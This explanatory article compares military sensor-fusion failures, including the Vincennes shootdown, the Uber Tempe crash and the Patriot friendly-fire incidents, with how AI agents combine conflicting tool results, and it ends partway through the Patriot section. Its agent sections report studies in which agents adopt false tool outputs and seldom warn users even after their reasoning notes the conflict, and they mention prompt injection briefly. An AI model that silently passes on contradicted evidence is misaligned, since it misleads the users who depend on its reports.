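# What military sensor fusion failures teach about AI systems that merge conflicting evidence

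## How sensor fusion works, and what an AI agent does that resembles it

Sensor fusion merges reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where. Air-defence networks, warships, robots and self-driving cars all depend on it, because each kind of sensor is weak where another is strong. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a radar often measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera does the reverse, so the two together locate an object better than either alone.

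A merged picture can be wrong even when every sensor works. It may contain a ghost track (a record of an object that does not exist), attach a correct reading to the wrong object, or give a wrong position with high confidence. Armed forces have encountered all of these faults, and some of the faults have caused deaths.

AI agents now face the same task. An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that calls tools such as a web search or a database and uses the results to decide what to do next. It has to merge these results as it goes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) explicitly links this work to multisensor fusion. It says that language models "now perform this fusion step" when they answer from retrieved documents, pool the answers of several agents or draw on stored memory.

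### From an echo to a named aircraft

Suppose an airliner is within range of two radars, A and B. Radar A sends out a pulse and receives an echo. The delay gives the distance, and the way the antenna was pointing gives the direction. A detection is a single report that something may be at a certain place at a certain time. It is uncertain because noise in the receiver sometimes crosses the detection threshold and looks just like an echo.

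Before the system can compare A's detection with B's, it has to convert both to the same coordinates and the same time. Each radar measures positions relative to itself, so the computer needs the exact position and orientation of both antennas. It also needs to know when each radar took its measurement, which is earlier than when the message arrived. If the system treats a ten-second-old report as current, it misplaces an airliner flying at 250 metres a second by 2.5 km. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a short buffer of past estimates, so that the system can insert a late report at its measurement time and recompute everything after it.

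The system builds a track from successive detections. The track is a running record of one supposed object's position, speed and heading, with an uncertainty for each. A new track is tentative at first. A common rule confirms it only after, for example, three detections in the last five sweeps of the antenna, which keeps most of the noise off the operator's screen but adds a short delay. If the aircraft drops out of sight, the system projects the track forward from its last known motion, lets the uncertainty grow, and deletes the track after a set number of misses.

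Every sweep brings new detections, and the system must decide which of them belongs to which track, a step called association. The computer predicts where the tracked aircraft should be, draws a region called the gate around that point, and ignores whatever falls outside it. The choice is easy if the gate contains one detection. When two aircraft cross, it may contain several, and the available methods range from picking the best overall pairing of detections with tracks to keeping several pairings with a probability for each. Assigning a detection to the wrong track is called mis-association, and it does lasting harm because every later step treats the stray reading as information about this aircraft.

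The system can only now combine the two radars' readings into a fused estimate, a single value computed from several sources, with a stated uncertainty. The last step is to assign an identity label, such as friend, hostile or civil. This relies on different evidence, including flight plans, the aircraft's behaviour and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. Systems can't average labels as they do distances, so they combine them using probabilities or related schemes such as Dempster's rule, or leave them to a person. The label then stays on the track, and if the system has attached one aircraft's IFF reply to another aircraft's track, the result looks exactly like a correct identification.

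### Merging two measurements

Suppose that radar A puts the airliner 100 km from a base, with an error of 2 km, and radar B puts it at 103 km, with an error of 1 km. "Error" here means the standard deviation: about two-thirds of a radar's readings fall within that distance of the truth. The square of the error is the variance, and the standard rule weights each reading $z$ by one over its variance $\sigma^2$:

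$$x = \frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2 + z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Radar A gets a weight of 1/4 and radar B a weight of 1. The fused distance is (25 + 103)/1.25 = 102.4 km, and its error is the square root of 1/1.25, or 0.89 km. This estimate is closer to the better radar's reading, and its error is smaller than either radar's. The Kalman filter, the standard tracking algorithm, weights its inputs the same way at every sweep, but uses the track's prediction in place of one of the two readings.

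If radar B reports 120 km instead of 103, the formula gives (25 + 120)/1.25 = 116 km. The stated error is still 0.89 km, because the expression for the error does not include the readings. The system would report just as confidently as before a position that is eight of A's standard errors from A's reading and four of B's from B's. If there are two aircraft, one at 100 km and one at 120, neither is at 116 km.

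Some of the more cautious rules have the same gap. Engineers use covariance intersection when two estimates may have errors in common, and it gives a larger error than the formula above. But *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) points out that this error also depends only on the input errors, not on how far apart the estimates are.

The formula is sound under demanding assumptions. Both readings must concern the same object. Their errors must be independent, because otherwise the same evidence counts twice. The stated size of the errors must be correct, and the errors must be random. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, which is the same in every reading. If a radar always adds 5 km, the average of a thousand readings will be very precise but still 5 km out. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to have the filter estimate the unknown offset as well. This works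 only if another source of information can reveal the offset.

### The conflict test

There is a simple check for disagreement. Take the difference between the two readings, square it, and divide by the sum of the variances:

$$d = \frac{(z_1 - z_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

This comes to 9/5, or 1.8, for 100 and 103 km, and 400/5, or 80, for 100 and 120 km. If both readings are of the same object and the stated errors are right, the value averages 1 and exceeds about 6.6 only one time in a hundred. A value of 80 would arise by chance less than once in a billion billion times. Trackers use the same quantity, in several dimensions, to compare each new detection with the track's prediction. The gate described above is a limit on this quantity.

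A high value means that something is wrong but doesn't show what, so before the system can reject a report, it needs a way to tell which one is faulty. *To Fuse or Not to Fuse* (2023), a study of flying robots, shows that the method depends on the number of sensors. With three or more, the robot can identify a faulty sensor because it disagrees with all the others. With two, the measure of disagreement is symmetrical, so the robot has to compare each sensor's reading with the robot's running estimate. The airliner's track can be used in the same way to rule out the 120 km report if the airliner was at 101 km one sweep ago, because it could not have travelled that far.

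Another option is to widen the error. Averaging the two error distributions with equal weight, instead of multiplying them as the standard formula does, gives 110 km with an error of about 10 km, which reflects the gap between the readings. This result is vague but not false. A system can also widen the error of only one sensor. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, rain makes a vehicle's camera fail the test repeatedly, so the system raises the camera's stated error and relies on the radar until the weather clears.

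The system can instead keep two hypotheses, one aircraft or two, and use later sweeps to choose between them. This is often the best course in crowded skies, but it takes more computing time and gives little help to an operator who has to act before the next sweep.

All of this depends on the stated errors. If the two radars' stated errors had been 20 km and 10 km, the same 20 km gap would have scored 0.8 and would not have been flagged. This is why calibration matters. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 50 aircraft "civil, 90% sure", it is well calibrated if 45 of them are civil and overconfident if only 30 (60%) are. A fusion system can check part of its calibration as it runs, without learning the truth, because its conflict scores should average about 1. If the average stays well above 1, a stated error is too small, a clock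 is off, or two sources are connected in a way the designers overlooked.

### How an agent merges its evidence

A haulage firm might ask an agent whether a 40-tonne lorry may cross a bridge tomorrow. The agent queries the road authority's database and finds a limit of 44 tonnes. It then searches the web and finds a local news article about a temporary limit of 18 tonnes. It also opens a roadside camera picture that shows lorries on the bridge.

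Each of these returns resembles a detection in that it has one source, one claim and one time. The article's date serves as its timestamp. The agent must then decide whether the article is about this bridge or another of the same name, which is association. Tools can also fail at this step. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, lists resolving a query to the wrong entity among the standard tool faults, and the agent still receives the result as authoritative. The closest thing the agent has to a track is its world model, the working account of the situation that it carries from one step to the next in its context (the text in front of it), its stored memory and its internal state. The limit it finally gives the firm corresponds to the fused estimate, and the verdict "do not cross" corresponds to the label.

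Some agents merge evidence in a separate stage. *EChO-Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about sound recordings, passes the outputs of several tools to a language model with instructions to drop what is irrelevant, combine overlapping observations, settle conflicts by comparing confidence or specificity, and arrange the rest in a chain. This is recognisably gating followed by fusion, except that the model does it by reading the outputs, whereas a tracker computes a distance. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to keeping a track. At every tool call, it rewrites its probability for the event and short summaries of the evidence. But it chooses its actions using the whole history, so the written belief serves more as notes than as the basis for those choices.

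A radar engineer can open the track file to see what the system holds about an aircraft. Many agents keep no such record, so researchers have to estimate an agent's world model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the agent moves through a small grid with a key and a door. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to recover what the agent's internal state represented about its location, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. As a separate measure, they also asked the model the same questions in words.

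An agent has an advantage when its sources disagree, because it can often find out why and look for more evidence. A radar reading of 120 km comes with no explanation of why it differs from one of 100 km. Averaging 44 and 18 tonnes gives 31, a limit that no source reported, so the agent has to choose between them. It can choose well by reading whether either limit is temporary, since a temporary limit overrides a permanent one for as long as it lasts.

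### What agents do when sources disagree

In practice, agents often accept what a tool returns. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a code executor, then altered what the tools returned. When the false value was plausible, it ended up in the final answer in 68.0% of cases for the search, 40.1% for the second model and 35.5% for the code executor. Some of this deference is reasonable, since people give agents tools to supply what the model lacks. But even on questions that a model had answered correctly with no tool, the false search result displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time, and the figure stayed above half for facts that never change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted roughly half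 of the false search values in a smaller test that did not include their successors.

The evidence suggests that AI agents often run a kind of conflict test that has no effect, though a fusion engineer would suspect that the test was missing. In runs where two Qwen models passed on a false result from the code executor, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96% of the time and usually contained the correct value as well. Yet across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value warned the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, counts it as a separate failure when an agent "silently picks one source and proceeds". When the user has asked for information, the benchmark accepts a clear report of the contradiction as the right response.

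Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the same split between checking and using evidence under tighter control, with twelve models and more than ten million trials. They asked a model to check a proposed answer, and separately let it use that answer. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases. In a tracker, the gate decides whether the update happens, but in these models the check is a separate process and does not necessarily determine whether the answer is used.

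Their account of the merging itself is close enough to the radar formula to allow a comparison. Before any outside evidence arrives, a model already has a spread of possible answers with different probabilities. The evidence raises the probability of the answer that it proposes, and it also changes how much the earlier spread counts:

$$\text{final log-odds} = w \times \text{earlier log-odds} + \text{push from the evidence}$$

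An ideal reasoner has $w = 1$, as the radar formula adds the full weight of both readings. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65. For bell-shaped errors, this is like a tracker multiplying its own track's error estimate by between 1.2 and 2.2 whenever a new report comes in. They also found that no single trust score per source describes the models' behaviour. Of two equally wrong values, one that the model already partly favoured moves the answer more, so a tool that makes the same mistakes as the model does more damage than a tool with the same number of random errors.

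Order also affects a model's answer, whereas the formula gives 102.4 km whichever radar goes first. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite forecasts, only one of which was right. Nearly all the models did better when the right source came last in the prompt. They also followed the more recent source more consistently than the one marked as reliable. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

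### Where the comparison is weak

The most basic difference is that an agent usually has no error figures. The road authority's database does not return "44 tonnes, plus or minus 2", and the news article has no variance. Without those figures, the agent can't apply the weighting formula or the conflict test. Supplying them doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to false search results and told the models to take them into account. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.10 reduced the average adoption rate only from 73.7% to 71.5%. The label "Low" worked slightly better, with a rate of 70.3%, compared with 75.4% when there was no label. By contrast, the radar formula gives a source with ten times the error a hundredth of the weight.

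Models can state their own confidence, but it may be poorly calibrated. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence on questions it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.879 with no tool, 0.901 with web search, and 0.948 after training in the use of search. The model was right far more often with search, but its remaining errors were harder to spot. Running code lowered its confidence in wrong answers, perhaps because a program gives definite feedback, whereas a web page gives only more text.

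Overconfident estimates damage the result when a proper fusion formula combines them with other evidence. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) treats verbal descriptions of an object's location as one more sensor and merges them with what a camera sees. In runs where the camera saw the object, vision alone scored −0.60 nats (a unit of information), on a scale where zero is no better than an uninformed guess. Adding estimates from general-purpose models lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22, so the system would have done better without them. A model trained to give calibrated estimates kept the score above zero throughout.

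Some agents do carry explicit uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to keep a list of claims about the situation, each with a probability in words, and another to act on that list. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) moves the merging out of the language model and into a separate program that updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the language model only chooses what to do. This is the closest thing to a radar tracker in the agent literature, but it needs a mathematical model of how the situation changes and how each observation arises. Such a model exists for the textbook puzzle and simulated network attack on which it was tested, but nobody has one for a web search about a bridge.

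The second difference is that an agent's evidence is mostly text, and text has an author who may want to mislead. Enemies also deceive sensors by jamming radars and launching decoys, and *A Framework for Robust Assimilation of Potentially Malign Third-Party Data* (Wright and Horowitz, 2018) presents statistical tests to reject false satellite-navigation data from road users. But these tests measure how probable a reading is under a model of the system, and there is no comparable model for news articles. Unlike a radar echo, text can also contain instructions, and an agent may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. Much therefore depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from, when, and who handled it. If a page names the road authority as its source, someone still has to authenticate that claim.

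Finally, engineers can test a radar by repeatedly flying an aircraft with a known position past the antenna and measuring the error in the readings. Hardly anyone runs comparable tests on the sources that agents read. Database researchers have long estimated the reliability of sources from the data, and one method gives each source a separate score for each subject area. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, then uses a language model to choose directly between conflicting values. The agent's own reliability is also hard to determine. In *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicting evidence, the same Gemini model scored 80% on personal-assistant tasks and 7% in another domain.

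These contrasts are sharpest when an agent is compared with a radar tracker. Armed forces also merge what *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) calls soft information, such as informants' reports, intercepted messages and open sources. An informant's report comes with no variance figure, and the informant has usually never been tested for accuracy and may be lying. In the kind of evidence it merges, an agent has more in common with an intelligence staff than with a radar tracker.

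## USS Vincennes, 1988: evidence attached to the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. But the crew attributed to it a military IFF reply it had not sent, and reported that it was descending towards them when it was climbing. Both mistakes occurred outside the tracking software. The first was certainly an association error, and the second may have been.

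The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports the findings of the American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The evidence is unusually good because the ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and missiles, recorded its data second by second, and Fogarty's team could compare this record with what the crew remembered.

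### Seven minutes

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civil traffic. Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats at the time. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. All times below are in UTC.

At 06:47 the radar picked up the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The flight had left 27 minutes late. The computer gave it track number 4474, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that came out of Iran. Its IFF equipment was sending Mode III code 6760. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

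At 06:48 the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as number 4131 over the data link that ships use to share tracks. The computer on Vincennes correctly matched 4474 and 4131 as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100. Mode II is military, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. A colleague queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but another operator tagged it "F-14" on the large display. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

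At 06:51 Vincennes told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles. He agreed, but ordered a warning first. An officer who had watched the track climb jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. On USS Sides, two men took the track for a regular civil flight. They believed they had told an officer, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

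At 06:52 the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and Rogers held his fire. At about 06:53:45 the tactical information coordinator, who passed the air picture to the commanders over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, when the airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

The captain of Sides had judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

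The airliner never answered the warnings, and the crew took its silence as evidence that it was hostile. But the pilot had his own association problem, because he had to work out that the warnings were meant for him. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and others an unidentified aircraft with a certain course and speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that ran a separate investigation, found that only one request was specifically coded for this aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that the agency also found that Vincennes could not hear the airliner talk to air traffic control.

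### The reply from the airfield

The Mode II reply probably came from the ground. The supervisor's IFF console accepted replies only from around a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By 06:49 the airliner had come seven nautical miles closer, but the console was still set to accept replies from the airfield.

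A military aircraft parked there could have answered the query. The ship would normally have been too far away to receive the answer, but that morning a layer of air near the surface trapped radio waves and carried them beyond the horizon, an effect known as ducting. In tracking terms, the gate had stayed in place while the track moved on, so it accepted readings it should have rejected.

Fogarty's investigators wrote only that a transport or fighter at the airfield "could have" produced the reply. General George Crist, who reviewed their report as head of US Central Command, called this plausible and said that nobody could verify the source. There is much stronger evidence that the reply did not come from the airliner. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. The ship's main computer queried every track once a minute and tied each answer to a track number, and it never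 held a Mode II reply for the airliner.

The ship had two answers to the same question, and the crew acted on the worse one, perhaps because somebody had announced it to the whole room. The crew also never linked the track to evidence that could have corrected that answer. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

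### A climb remembered as a descent

The gap between the recorded altitudes and the crew's memories is wide:

| Moment | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude one crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles away | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 nautical miles away | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| Shortly before launch | 12,000 | 7,800 and descending |
| Launch | 12,950 | 7,000 to 8,000 |

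The remembered altitudes are too high at first and too low later, so together they indicate a dive. Three other people supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached this view independently.

The equipment made the mistake hard to notice. The large displays showed position, course and speed but not altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number off a small panel, remember it and read it again. Crist found that the officer who advised Rogers on the air threat passed on the report of a descent without looking at the panel directly in front of him.

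The false information also passed up the chain of command. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

### The track-number explanation

Rogers later offered an explanation for the descent that does not involve misreading. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes it based on interviews with Rogers.

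The computer dropped 4474 as the airliner's track number without any alert, which freed the number for reuse. Another American ship had given 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending and accelerating over the Gulf of Oman. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then joined the data link and passed this track to Vincennes. As the airliner neared 20 nautical miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He meant the airliner, but an operator typed in the four digits instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and the console showed the A-6, at 459 knots and descending from 12,000 feet.

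The ship's own data show part of this. According to the timeline in the *Formal Investigation*, the computer dropped track number 4474 at 06:48, and at 06:51 Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft under the same number, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast. During the next minute, an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. His panel would have shown the wrong aircraft, 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

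The rest depends on the account of Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it. The investigators could not recover what anyone did at the captain's console. The ship recorded its radio traffic, but the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal circuit the crew spoke on. No record therefore shows that Rogers asked the question, or that anyone answered with the A-6's figures.

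Dotterway's statistics support him less strongly than she concluded. She plotted altitude against range from the ship's data, and the correlation went from −0.293 to −0.997 when she left out the single reading for 4474. This shows that the reading came from a second aircraft, which was already clear from the timeline, but not that the crew mistook one for the other. The speeds are better evidence. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft at 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448, while the airliner's recorded speed never rose above 385.

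The timing counts against the explanation. Track 4474, the A-6, disappeared from the system forty seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Fogarty's team found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about then and false afterwards, so the A-6 can't have been on anyone's panel during the false reports. It may have started the idea of a descent earlier, since some of the crew remembered one between 25 and 20 nautical miles.

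The investigators ruled out a "track crossover" only in the sense that no second aircraft carried the number 4131, which leaves open whether someone asked for the old number. The Naval History and Heritage Command now retells the explanation as fact, which is more than the evidence supports. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) were more careful, giving *The Vincennes Incident* the subtitle "Another Player on the Stage?" Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the Aegis data, gave a talk in 2009 to counter "myths" about the incident, but the notice for it (Johns Hopkins APL, 2009) doesn't list them.

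### Stress, or the wrong column

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft might well dive. The theory explains the direction of the errors, but it is hard to test because almost any misreading under fire would fit it.

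Fogarty's report also raises the more mundane possibility that the coordinator or his listeners mixed up range and altitude. The coordinator remembered calling out both at every mile from 11 nautical miles inward. If someone hears "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent that Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 nautical miles. The match may be a coincidence, but a mix-up fits the late reports better than the A-6 does. It is also compatible with the psychiatric explanation, because a man who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he is reading the wrong column.

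The recordings show what the airliner did and which codes the main computer received from it, but not what the coordinator saw or why he said what he said. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators matched one man's memory of it to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling past that height.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty's account describes the reverse of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

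### How a tracker decides what belongs where

Tracking programs make this kind of choice at every sweep. The simplest method is nearest neighbour, in which each track takes the closest detection. Suppose that two aircraft were last seen at 0 and 10 km along a line, with no known speed, and that the next sweep gives detections at 6 and 17 km. These are the squared distances:

| | Detection at 6 | Detection at 17 |
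|---|---|---|
| Track at 0 | 36 | 289 |
| Track at 10 | 16 | 49 |

If the program picks a detection for each track independently, it assigns the detection at 6 to both. It then updates two aircraft from one reading and may open a third track for the unused detection at 17.

A rule that each detection can go to only one track prevents this, but the order of the choices then matters. If the program pairs the closest two first, the track at 10 gets the detection at 6, with a squared distance of 16. The track at 0 then gets the detection at 17, with a squared distance of 289, for a total of 305. The total is lowest, at 36 + 49 = 85, when the program accepts a slightly worse match for the detection at 6 by giving it to the track at 0, and gives the detection at 17 to the track at 10.

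The sum of squares is more than a convenient score. If the errors are bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, both detections are real and neither pairing was likelier beforehand, the odds between the two pairings are

$$\frac{P(\text{total } 85)}{P(\text{total } 305)} = e^{(305-85)/2\sigma^2}$$

With an error of 5 km, the best pairing is about 81 times as likely as the other, but with an error of 10 km it is only 3 times as likely. Ten tracks and ten detections allow 3,628,800 pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently, without trying them all.

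At odds of 3 to 1, a program that always picks the more likely pairing will be wrong a quarter of the time. One alternative, joint probabilistic data association, updates each track with a weighted mixture of the detections. The track at 0 receives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 17 = 8.75, and the track at 10 receives 14.25. This reduces the error when the more likely pairing is wrong, but it turns two detections 11 km apart into two values 5.5 km apart, and aircraft that fly close together may merge on the screen.

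Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps both pairings until later sweeps provide enough evidence to choose between them. If the pairing with the total of 85 is correct, both aircraft are moving the same way, and the next detections should appear near 12 and 24. If the pairing with the total of 305 is correct, they should appear near 2 and 34. One more sweep would probably be enough to tell which is correct. However, the number of hypotheses multiplies at every sweep, so the program has to keep discarding unlikely ones.

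At 06:50, the crew of Vincennes could have concluded either that the aircraft was an F-14, or that it was an airliner and the Mode II reply came from something else. The second query, the steady 6760 code and the recorded climb all favoured the airliner. But the display already labelled the aircraft "F-14", and no procedure required the crew to weigh later evidence against that label.

### Tempe, 2018: a track that lost its past

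A machine can also lose evidence that it has already attached to the right object. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along a lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

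The software could have predicted her path from her earlier positions without knowing what she was. Instead, its motion estimate depended on the label, which was its least certain information. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes.

Other faults contributed. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a design meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking by one second. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

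### Two people, one name

A language model often has little more than a name to identify who or what a retrieved document is about, and two things can share a name, as they can a track number like 4474. Retrieval systems make this harder by cutting documents into short passages, because the sentence that identifies which John Smith a document is about may be in a passage the system doesn't retrieve.

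Lee, Ye and Choi built the first large test of this problem, *AmbigDocs* (2024). They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and things that share a name, to collect documents about each one. They then generated questions that contain only the shared name and have a different correct answer for each bearer. For example, "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" comes with documents about several men called Michael Jordan, and a good answer identifies where each man studied. The models they tested often gave an answer without specifying whom it was about, or merged facts about different people as if they were one person.

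A merged answer is mis-association in text, and it is hard to catch because every fact in it has a genuine source. A reader who checks each citation will find that the document contains the claim. The error is in assuming that the documents describe the same person. The conflict test may also miss this error, because a birthplace from one man's page and a university from another's do not contradict each other.

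Wang, Prasad and colleagues made the task harder in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). Their dataset, RAMDocs, starts from questions about shared names and adds irrelevant documents and documents with false answers. The model has to give every valid answer and no false ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, did this on 32.6% of the questions. A model also fails if it repeats a false answer from a document or leaves out a valid one, so the figure doesn't measure how often it confuses namesakes. Current models are much stronger and may do considerably better.

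Their remedy resembles what a tracker does. Separate copies of the model each answered from a single document, then debated over several rounds. Another model combined their answers, keeping those about different people with the same name and rejecting those that looked false. On AmbigDocs, this scored up to 11.4 percentage points higher than strong conventional methods. Because the documents start out separate, the system has to decide explicitly which ones belong together, whereas a model that reads them all at once can merge two people without making that decision.

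## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: tracks of missiles that did not exist

In Iraq in 2003, the screens of American Patriot batteries showed tracks of objects that did not exist, whereas the crew of Vincennes had attached real evidence to the wrong aircraft. A Patriot battery is a ground-based air-defence unit with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the sky, classifies them by height, speed and path, and can fire without waiting for an operator. During the invasion, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a Patriot radar locked on to a third friendly aircraft.

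### Three incidents

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried its IFF, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a landing jet could meet them. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

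On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first, and his radar-seeking missile disabled the battery but injured nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover and that the radar had identified the jet as a foe, but it did not name a type of missile. The pilot had also mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

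On 2 April, near Karbala, a battery reported an American F/A-18 to its command centre as a ballistic missile, and the centre designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Both batteries and the centre relied on Patriot equipment, so if the fault lay in how Patriot classified tracks, their agreement added little evidence that the jet was a missile.

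The television reporter Robert Riggs spent the first part of the war with the battery that fired. According to unnamed sources in Riggs (2004), *Blue On Blue*, the operators could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they fired before anyone looked. A battery about 100 miles further south had more time. Its screen also showed White's companion aircraft as a ballistic missile. Despite orders to launch, its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

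### Ghost tracks and mislabelled aircraft

A ghost missile and a real aircraft labelled as a missile can look the same on the screen, but they are different faults. Riggs saw both in Kuwait, and ghosts were more common. They appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to DefenseTech's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*. The article also quotes a log entry, from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track". The missile launched before the crew could override it. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but nobody warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

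According to the official findings, the two downed jets were real aircraft that had been misclassified. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that this fault was also known, because a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crews were not warned about it in training.

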